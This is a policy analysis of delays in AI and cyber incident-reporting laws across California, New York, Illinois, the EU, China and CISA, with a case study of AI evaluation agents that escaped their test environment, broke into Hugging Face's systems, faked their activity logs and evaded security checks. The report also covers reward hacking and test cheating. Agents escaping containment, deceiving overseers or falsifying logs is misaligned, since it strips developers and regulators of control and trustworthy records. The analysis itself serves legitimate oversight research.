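| 10 November 2026 | The review is still pending | 1,701 |

CISA pushed its target for the cyber incident reporting rule to May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025) and then to September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the mandate is still not in effect and that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. More than four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA, the law still doesn't require a private power company to tell CISA that it has been hacked.

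Congress's deadlines allowed for about three and a half years of this wait, roughly three quarters of the time that had passed by November 2026. CISA published its proposal only a few weeks late, and the rest of the delay came between the proposal and the final rule.

One reason for the delay was the size of the task. The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Many comments asked CISA to cover fewer organisations, reduce the burden and align the rule with other federal reporting requirements. Aligning the requirements is especially slow, because officials have to compare each existing one with the new rule. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into this work, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize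 incident reporting* (2026). CISA was still gathering opinions at town halls in June 2026, more than two years after it proposed the rule (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

The White House review may be one of the shorter steps. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says reviewers have cleared many final rules within a few weeks. But the law firm that published it advises companies to use the review to press for changes to the rule's scope, deadlines and record-keeping, the same subjects they raised in their comments.

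The delay under CIRCIA is a poor guide to how long a frontier AI reporting rule would take. A rule for a handful of developers would attract fewer comments and overlap with fewer existing duties. However, those developers can afford good lawyers to contest it, and if a federal AI law left the definition of an incident to an agency, reporting would again have to wait for the agency's rule. California avoided that wait by putting the definition and the deadlines in the statute. The EU also let its duties begin without waiting for the Commission's rules of procedure.

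### Guidance that developers help to write

Governments can also lose time by negotiating guidance with the companies that will use it. The EU's Code of Practice missed its deadline partly because its many participants raised competing objections and the drafters couldn't simply overrule the large developers, who were free not to sign.

The time the Commission spent on the Code helped get most large developers to sign it, which gives the AI Office a common set of commitments to check. If officials had written the Code alone, they might have finished sooner but then spent months arguing with each company about what the Act required. China's standards committee issued its technical document on day 234, but it dealt mainly with what chatbots may say, and companies had to pass the review whether or not they liked the document.

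Negotiation adds the most delay when a duty can't start until the negotiation is finished. The EU avoided this by setting the start date in the AI Act.

### Money and technical staff

A legislature can pass a law in any month, but it usually sets budgets once a year. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 nearly three months into California's budget year, so the staff positions he later requested had to wait for the next budget.

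CISA had planned town halls on CIRCIA for 9 March to 2 April 2026, but had to cancel them when Congress stopped funding its parent department. In a notice reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026), the agency warned that the funding lapse would probably delay the final rule as well. The town halls took place in June, about three months late. The lapse explains only part of the delay, since CISA had missed the legal deadline before the lapse began. The May target was also doubtful from the start, because staff would have had only weeks to use what they heard at the town halls.

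Even a funded agency can't always add staff quickly. According to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026), in September 2026 CISA was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies while finishing the CIRCIA rule and setting up a new structure for working with industry. Recruits need vetting and training, and the experienced staff who train them are often also writing the rules.

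Pay makes the problem worse for AI oversight. The people best able to judge a safety report can usually earn far more at the companies that write them, and government salary scales tend to be fixed. The AI Office, which was short of staff when enforcement began, has to recruit from the same small pool. A larger budget will fund more posts but may not raise salaries. Agencies can compete by offering interesting work and unusual access to information, though these appeal to some experts more than others.

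### Systems that have to be secure

Cal OES, the agency that receives California's AI reports, also runs one of the state's most delayed technology projects. Next Generation 9-1-1 is meant to replace a 1980s emergency call system with a digital one that locates callers more accurately and accepts photos and text messages. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee reports that the agency first asked for money in the 2018–19 budget and expected to finish by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. The agency now expects to finish in 2030. The state has spent $456.6 million since 2019, most of it on monthly running costs.

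The pandemic caused the first delays, and the project's design caused many of the later ones. Cal OES divided the state into four regions with a statewide backup, and hired four vendors who all had to connect to roughly 450 dispatch centres. When 23 centres began moving their voice calls to the new network, there were reports of outages and lost or misrouted calls. Cal OES paused the project in late 2024. It later concluded that having so many vendors made faults harder to fix, and that testing burdened dispatchers, who were still answering calls on the old system. It now plans to use a single statewide network.

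A web portal for AI reports is much easier to build than a replacement for California's emergency call system. That system handles more than 25 million calls a year, and someone can die within minutes if it fails. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their incident reports are normally due within 15 days. The portal doesn't replace a system that must keep running in the meantime, and it needs no equipment at hundreds of other sites. If it fails, a developer can phone Cal OES and arrange another way to deliver the report.

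Security is the hardest part of the portal, but California's cybersecurity centre already handled sensitive company information before SB 53. If the portal did open months after the duties began, technical difficulty would do little to justify the delay.

The 9-1-1 project is a better guide to another risk, that legislators will learn of a delay when they have little chance to shorten it. The committee's staff found that Cal OES's earlier updates had left out or understated serious problems. The state's Legislative Analyst, who advises legislators on spending, noted that the project lacked close oversight, partly because it counted as telecommunications and so did not go through the state's usual checks on information technology. Legislators already struggle to follow SB 53, since its August hearing ended without a count of the reports received.

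### A new office or an existing one

An existing agency already has offices, lawyers and a payroll when a law passes, but it may have nobody who understands the subject. A new body can hire specialists from the start, but it has to set up everything else. The European Commission has tried both approaches. Christoph notes that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had a larger staff and could draw on years of experience with competition law, which helps to explain why it opened formal proceedings within months. The AI Office had to build much of its expertise while the law was already in force.

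New York and Illinois copied much of California's law but made different choices about who should run it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| First duties begin | 1 January 2026 (94 days) | 1 January 2027 (378 days) | 1 January 2027 (179 days) |
| Later duties | – | – | Frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 (544 days) |
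| Office | Existing emergency agency | New office in the financial regulator | Existing emergency agency |
| Power to make rules | Only to accept federal equivalents | Broad | No general power in the Act |
| Main source of money | State budget | Large developers | Large developers |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act places its new office inside the Department of Financial Services. State officials said this would build on the department's experience with complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The department knows how to examine companies, protect confidential files and collect penalties, but it probably knows less about testing frontier models. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department's authority now extends to large AI developers outside finance.

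The office has much broader power to make rules than Cal OES. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lets the office adopt any regulations it needs to implement the Act and consider new reporting requirements, including further information after a critical safety incident. If an incident exposes a gap in the form, officials could fix it without waiting for another bill, though the rulemaking could take a long time, as it has at CISA.

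New York originally planned to move faster than California, and the legislature's first version set the duties to start 90 days after the bill became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her approval depended on the legislature passing agreed changes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Those changes, which she signed on 27 March 2026, moved the start to 1 January 2027. The original 90 days had run out on 19 March, so developers would have had to prepare for a text that the governor and legislators had already agreed to replace.

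Illinois relies on its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, much as California relies on Cal OES. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI law on 6 July 2026, and Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first state AI law to require independent audits of developers' compliance. The law gives the agency no general rulemaking power, though the agency can decide what a developer's basic disclosure statement must contain.

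Some newer laws require large developers to identify themselves to the state, which is one of the laws' more useful ideas. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from January 2027 a large developer must file a statement with its name, addresses, main owners and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state. New York has a similar requirement. The statement is easy to file, and both states will publish lists of the companies that have done so. California has no such list, and almost a year after SB 53 passed, a senior legislator was still unsure whether the law covered anyone.

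Illinois delays the harder duties until 2028, which gives developers time to find auditors and the agency a year to learn from incident reports first. The delay also means Illinois won't require a published safety framework until 544 days after signature. Large developers already publish one under California's law, so Illinois probably gives up little by waiting.

These lead times are weak evidence that new offices are slower. New York allowed twice as long as Illinois, but it also had to finish the text of its law. The duties in all three states start on 1 January, so each lead time depends partly on when the governor signed. If Pritzker had signed the Illinois law on 29 September, its lead time would have been 94 days, the same as California's.

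### Ways to save time, and what they cost

A legislature can save the most time by writing duties that apply without further rules. SB 53's incident reports were due from January 2026 even if Cal OES never issued a regulation. Such duties are less clear, because legislators have to define unfamiliar events in advance and only another bill can correct the definitions. New York's law is a sensible compromise, since its duties begin on a fixed date whether or not the office has made rules, and the office can add detail later. Developers then have less legal certainty, because they may build a reporting process around the statute and have to change it a year later.

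Interim forms take less work and carry less risk. CISA announced an improved form for voluntary reports on 9 November 2026, while its mandatory rule was still at the White House. It covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes attackers' behaviour in terms that security staff already use. CISA can protect what companies send from public disclosure. But only willing companies will use a voluntary form, and Mascellino notes that CISA didn't say whether it would use the same form under the final rule. The European Commission could also have issued an interim incident template, instead of leaving developers without one until 94 days after the duty to report began. A two-page draft in August 2025 would have produced uneven reports and needed revision, but developers would at least have known what to include.

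Legislatures could also provide money earlier. New York and Illinois will charge large developers the cost of running their laws, which protects the offices from later budget cuts and ties their income to the work. But the charges begin only when the developers' duties do, so they can't pay for the months of preparation before that. A legislature could put start-up money in the bill and recover it from the first year's charges. If legislators changed the bill late, as they did in California, the sum could be wrong or go to the wrong agency.

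Agencies can borrow experts while they recruit their own. The EU does this on a large scale with its scientific panel, and a smaller agency could borrow a few researchers from universities or another government's testing institute. Borrowed experts may leave just as they become useful, and many have worked for AI companies or hope to. Checking for conflicts of interest takes time, and the European Commission needed 260 days after applications closed to announce its panel. Skipping the checks would bring experts in sooner, but a developer could use an undisclosed conflict to challenge their findings.

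The last method is to accept a report that a developer already sends elsewhere. Once the New York and Illinois duties begin in January 2027, a single incident could require three state filings, due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. All three states can instead accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule. California and New York must designate that rule by regulation. Illinois can do so on its agency's website, which is faster but gives developers less assurance that the arrangement will last. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits, so a rule could satisfy California and New York but not Illinois.

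A state that accepts compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own may not receive the incident reports. New York requires developers to send it copies when they file their federal reports, but California doesn't. For now, accepting federal equivalents saves no time because the federal government has no such rule for frontier AI. CIRCIA probably wouldn't qualify even when it is finished, since Congress wrote it for attacks on infrastructure and the states want rules aimed at catastrophic risk from AI.

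### How much of the delay is a choice

The fast cases suggest that long delays are avoidable. California used an existing agency and a short form to make developers report after 94 days. China cleared its first generative AI services within 174 days, before publishing its technical guidance. Neither government waited for complete standards, a new institution or a full staff. The EU's enforcement powers could also have started earlier, because legislators chose the date and the AI Office already existed.

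The two fast cases, California and China, do not show that a government can learn to judge the dangers of a frontier model in six months. California's reporting duty began quickly, but the state has not shown that anyone has assessed a usable report under it. China assessed filings quickly with the help of provincial offices and a registry that was already 16 months old. It also asked mostly about content, which its officials had long experience of policing.

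The slow cases suggest that governments can't always end the delay when they want to. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline Congress set for its rule, then missed two later targets it set itself. Cal OES had a dedicated telephone charge to fund its 9-1-1 system and still fell eight years behind. In these cases officials had accepted a date but couldn't meet it because they had misjudged the work, lost their funding or needed agreement from too many people.

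Lawmakers can shorten the planned part of a delay by setting an earlier date in the law. The planned part accounts for all of the EU's 780-day wait for enforcement powers and about three quarters of CIRCIA's delay so far. But governments still need to train analysts and settle disagreements about definitions, and if that work isn't finished by the earlier date, developers will be sending reports to people who can't use them. Governments can start some of this work before a law passes. The Commission set up the AI Office about five months before the AI Act was signed, and an agency that expects a reporting law can draft its form and advertise its first posts while legislators debate the bill.

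## Whether the reports reveal what governments need to know

An earlier start date helps only if the law covers the events a government needs to hear about. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating internally had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. By then California's reporting duty had applied for more than six months, and the EU's for almost a year.

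Lawyers, officials and outside investigators have examined the Hugging Face attack closely enough to go through the legal tests one at a time, although one event can't show how well a law works in general.

### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 requires a report only for a critical safety incident. An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly lists four kinds.

| What happens | Harm or risk the law also requires | Attack on Hugging Face |
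|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Harm from the catastrophe | Damage far too small |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

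Under the law, an event is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The attack hurt nobody and caused limited financial harm, so Arnold and Llerena rule out the first three categories.

Legislators amended the bill to add the condition that stolen weights or loss of control must cause death or bodily injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a guide to the law. Without that condition, OpenAI would have had to decide whether it had lost control of its agents, and the answer is not obvious. John Lindsay, OpenAI's witness at the August hearing, said the company considers whether a model was working towards the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it, according to CalMatters' transcript. The agents attacked another company to do well on a test, so they were arguably working towards their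 objective.

The deception category requires no injury, but an event has to meet all of its conditions at once.

The evidence of deception grew stronger over the summer. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents might just have used every available means to finish their task. On 26 August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Pho's account for Mission Local, and it is hard to see how that could be anything other than deception. They had also evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

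Commentators disagree about the law's exception for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception covers only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack inside a closed environment. The wording supports Arnold and Llerena. A developer that deliberately tests whether its model will deceive it shouldn't have to report that the model did, but OpenAI had not planned an attack on another company.

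Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, and a lawyer could reasonably argue either way about whether this attack met it. Arnold and Llerena argue that most improvements in AI increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that this attack was still a long way from mass injury or destruction. But about 700 agents joined the attack, the deception category doesn't require actual harm, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk, as quoted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), expressly covers a model that evades its developer's control.

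Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the August hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs 16 days later. In September Cal OES was still defending the law's narrow scope, and it has given no public sign of reconsidering the case.

Anthropic's three cases fit the law even less well. Kyla Guru, its witness at the hearing, said that the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake and that the models believed they were still in an exercise. A model that breaks into a real company because its instructions were wrong hasn't necessarily deceived its developer. One of the models also wasn't a frontier model, so SB 53 didn't require a report about it, even though it had entered an organisation's systems.

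### Whether a report should wait for harm

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That limit is sensible, because an office that asked for two staff positions to run the reporting system couldn't keep up with reports of every stolen password and phishing attack. But in this case AI carried out the attack, and a law could require companies to report such attacks without requiring them to report every incident.

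Arnold and Llerena consider the present rule circular because officials need the details in a report to judge whether the event was reportable. They would require California's short report for a wider range of events and keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

OpenAI had several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A team at the company noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July.

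If SB 53 had covered escapes that hurt nobody, its 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report the May escape by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack. But if the company had treated only the June alert as a reportable discovery, its report would have been due on 12 July, three days after the attack began.

A report in June might not have prevented anything. Cal OES had no power to order OpenAI to stop the evaluation, and the company's staff might not have thought the escape worth reporting. A broader rule could also send a small office more trivial reports than it can handle. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and Anthropic searched about 141,000 test logs to find its three cases. One practical rule would be to require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission or gets out of an environment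 meant to contain it. Both seem much rarer than cheating and are easier to establish than deception.

### The EU's dispute over tests

The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Even if counted from OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, the five-day period ended on 26 July. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a week later, on 2 August.

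But OpenAI may not have had to report the attack at all. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that the duty to report incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI says that a research model it never released was mainly responsible.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, which supports this conclusion. A company would struggle to argue that its duties for a model it sells disappear whenever it tests that model internally. Regulators won't be able to rely on this point if the next attack involves only unreleased models.

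Where the models ended up could also matter. According to *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, the exemption for development doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase seems to describe trials that a developer chooses to run in the real world. Hugging Face's servers are clearly part of the real world, but OpenAI meant to keep its test contained. Anthropic's tests come closer to fitting the phrase because they ran with a live internet connection, though by mistake.

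The Commission may have a way around the exemption. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with its plans said it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers doubt the Act extends that far. Meanwhile, the AI Office has asked providers of the most advanced models whether they run them in environments the models can't break out of. The answers could help officials judge a company's precautions even if the law doesn't allow a fine for the escape itself.

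The dispute matters beyond this case because companies run their most demanding tests before release. Küsters notes that aviation addresses the same problem by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in normal service. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents in tests before release, which it could do through the Code of Practice or new guidance without amending the Act.

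### What a Chinese filing would have shown

A Chinese filing would probably not have revealed a similar attack, because developers don't have to file unreleased models. Tests of a released model might also have missed the danger, because a model can answer thousands of sample questions acceptably and still attack a server when it runs as an agent.

If the CAC learned of such an attack from another source, it could refuse to clear the developer's next public service, a power Cal OES lacks, but it might never find out. No Chinese developer had disclosed a similar event by late July, although KQED notes that one may still have happened.

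### Four ways a report can fail

A government with a reporting law may still learn nothing for four reasons:

- The report is never due.
- The report says too little.
- Nobody able to judge the report reads it.
- The people who read the report can't share it.

Outsiders can't easily count the incidents that companies didn't have to report, because they don't know about them. KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that kept quiet about it, and concluded that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say. The EU has a similar problem. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI may or may not have broken the law, because the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

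A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on the German-language wiki they took over, and outside researchers discovered the posts. A company with poor monitoring may therefore file fewer reports than a careful one.

A valid report on California's form can contain little information. Even if SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have filled in all four required items in a few lines and left out the warnings in May and June, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The company's technical report, published in August, included those warnings and disclosed that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. That finding would help an official judge whether such an attack is likely to happen again, but California's form doesn't require anything like it.

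The Commission expects more detail. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. This suggests officials read the report on the wiki for its substance.

The documents that companies publish may also leave out important risks. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI hasn't published risk assessments it committed to, including on loss of control. This could be a violation because SB 53 holds companies to their own published commitments, but it is only an allegation for now. The complaint came from outside the government, which fits ARI's objection that California has no systematic way to check compliance.

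There is less direct evidence that unqualified readers are a problem, because California hasn't confirmed receiving any reports. OpenAI's experience suggests that assessing an incident is difficult even for specialists. Its on-call staff had the June alert, knew the systems and could ask colleagues, yet they let the evaluation continue. A state official with a short written summary would have much less information. Cal OES has at least one specialist, but the people best equipped to judge such an attack mostly work elsewhere. Lindsay said OpenAI was already sharing its lessons with government AI institutes in the US and UK, which it did voluntarily.

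Restrictions on sharing could waste the most useful warnings. Under SB 53's default schedule, large developers' second quarterly summaries of internal-use risk were due around the start of July. By then, OpenAI had seen both the May escape and the June alert, and the attack was about a week away. If the company had assessed the risk from these events, it could have used its summary to warn the state before the attack.

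But Cal OES doesn't have to review the summaries and has no express authority to pass them to the federal government. A lawyer might find a way to share one in an emergency, but a cautious agency would probably keep it to itself. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information about threats to national security. The EU's AI Act is somewhat more flexible. It allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries that have agreed to protect it.

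### What voluntary disclosure left out

Governments learned of the attack without a mandatory report. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own logs, where it found three more cases. Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), says policy should above all encourage rapid disclosure. He warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reporting and leave government and industry less informed.

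Laseter's warning is a good reason not to punish companies for what they report, but a weaker reason to leave reporting voluntary, because legislators can design a reporting requirement that companies have less reason to fear. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies send a simple notice first and the details once they have dealt with the problem. They also point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that share the most attract the most scrutiny. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to force companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

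Voluntary disclosure also lets a company decide what outsiders may examine. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local. This period covered the June alert and the attack, but not the escape that staff noticed in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. In July, Arnold and Llerena had listed several of these subjects among the things the public still needed to know.

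OpenAI filled part of this gap itself by acknowledging in its technical report that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A company concerned only with its reputation would have left that out. But the public has to take OpenAI's word for how its staff handled those signals, because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine this.

The other disclosures are also mixed evidence for relying on companies' goodwill. Anthropic went looking for incidents that nobody had accused it of, but OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly. Hugging Face had already announced its own breach when OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own part in the attack.

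Prosecutors may eventually get more information. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. These inquiries could uncover documents that a four-item form would not. But they began only after the attack became public, and they can't help officials respond to an incident known only to the company.

The attack also shows that a short lead time doesn't ensure that a government learns what it needs to know. California's duties began quickly, but the agency decided that OpenAI had nothing to report. Even if Cal OES had opened the portal on the first day with a full staff of experts, the law wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell them about the attack.

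## Whether oversight can be ready in time if advanced AI comes soon

Legislators can close the gaps that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but a better law will have a lead time of its own. Some forecasters expect very capable AI to arrive before such a law could take effect. The argument that oversight will come too late has three premises:

- Advanced AI may arrive by a given date.
- Oversight begins a given time after a legislature enacts it.
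- Oversight that begins after advanced AI arrives can't help.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI has gone from struggling with a single line of code to producing most of the leading developers' software. He adds, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), that policy, "and especially legislation", moves very slowly. Amodei still wants legislation, so he evidently thinks late oversight would have some use.

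### What the forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI progress, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

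Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. The article defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. On 25 November 2026, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

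Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. In the conversation itself, he gave a 10–20% chance of a self-reinforcing software explosion over the next three years, which is a slightly lower estimate for a longer period.

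These forecasts predict different events, so the gaps between their numbers overstate how much the forecasters disagree. An AI could match a typical office worker and satisfy Legg's definition without being able to replace a research team. Erdil could therefore agree with Legg's 65% and still give his own event a 20% chance. The AI Futures Project's two events also differ, since a system that automates AI research might still be worse than a surgeon or a trial lawyer.

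Automated AI research is probably the most important milestone for frontier oversight. Companies could then improve their models much faster, with fewer employees who understand the work and could warn officials about it. A government worried about AI helping people make biological weapons might need to act well before then.

The main evidence behind the AI Futures Project's change comes from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November at less than 4%.

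The forecasters' different methods give arrival dates for a superhuman AI researcher that range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they use overlapping data, some of which comes from Anthropic's reports about itself. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Such forecasts can change faster than a legislature can respond. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the large revision came three months later. A law with an 18-month lead time would see about six quarterly updates before it took effect, and any of them could make its schedule look dangerously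 slow or needlessly hurried.

Sceptics suspect that companies exaggerate how soon AI will improve itself. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic had called for a pause days after confidentially filing to go public, which gave critics reason to suspect a business strategy.

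But recent forecasts have more often underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same error applied to a prediction for the end of 2027, the event would arrive between then and early 2030. This record is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, but it covers ordinary progress, and nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

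### Calculating the chance of being late

Let F(t) be the chance that a chosen event has happened by date t. If a legislature enacts a law on date D and the law has lead time L, oversight begins on D + L. The chance that it begins too late is therefore F(D + L).

If a law were signed on 1 July 2027, its duties would begin on 3 October 2027 with California's 94-day lead time, or on 1 January 2029 with an 18-month lead time. If regulators had to wait 780 days for their powers, as in the EU, they would get them on 19 August 2029.

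The forecasters gave odds for the end of a year, so most of the figures below are limits. Because F can't fall over time, a 65% chance by the end of 2027 means at least a 65% chance by August 2029.

| Event | Late on 3 October 2027 | Late on 1 January 2029 | Late on 19 August 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | Unknown | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks (AI Futures Project) | At most 35–65% | At least 35–65% | At least 35–65% |
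| Minimal AGI (Legg) | At most 65% | At least 65% | At least 65% |
| Intelligence explosion surpasses human experts (Erdil) | At most 20% | About 20% | At least 20% |
| Full automation (Erdil) | Below 50% | Below 50% | Below 50% |

More exact numbers require an assumption about how the chance is spread over time. The simplest assumption is that, as long as the event hasn't happened, it has the same chance of happening each day. If a forecaster gives the event probability p within T days, its probability within t days is then F(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T).

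The next table applies this formula to two forecasts of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range is a 50% chance before 2028, and Erdil's forecast is a 20% chance before 2029.

| Date | 50% before 2028 | 20% before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027, signature | 32% | 6% |
| 3 October 2027, after 94 days | 42% | 9% |
| 1 January 2029, after 18 months | 73% | 20% |
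| 19 August 2029, after 780 days | 81% | 25% |

Cutting the lead time from 18 months to 94 days reduces the chance of being late by 31 percentage points on the shorter timeline and by 11 points on Erdil's. Fast implementation therefore helps much more for someone with short timelines, as long as the event doesn't come before the law is signed. An agency can't reduce the 32% chance that the event comes before signing, which depends on how quickly the legislature acts. Signing the 94-day law six months later, on 1 January 2028, would raise its chance of being late from 42% to 57%.

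Assuming an equal chance each day is crude. If AI speeds up its own development, the daily chance should rise over time, so the table's early figures would be too high and its later ones too low. That would make a short lead time even more valuable.

The 94-day row also counts only the days until developers have a duty. Anyone using F(D + L) to judge a real law should measure L up to the day when officials can understand and act on reports, which can come much later.

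### The bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main limit on developers |
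|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards and possible limits on the pace of development |

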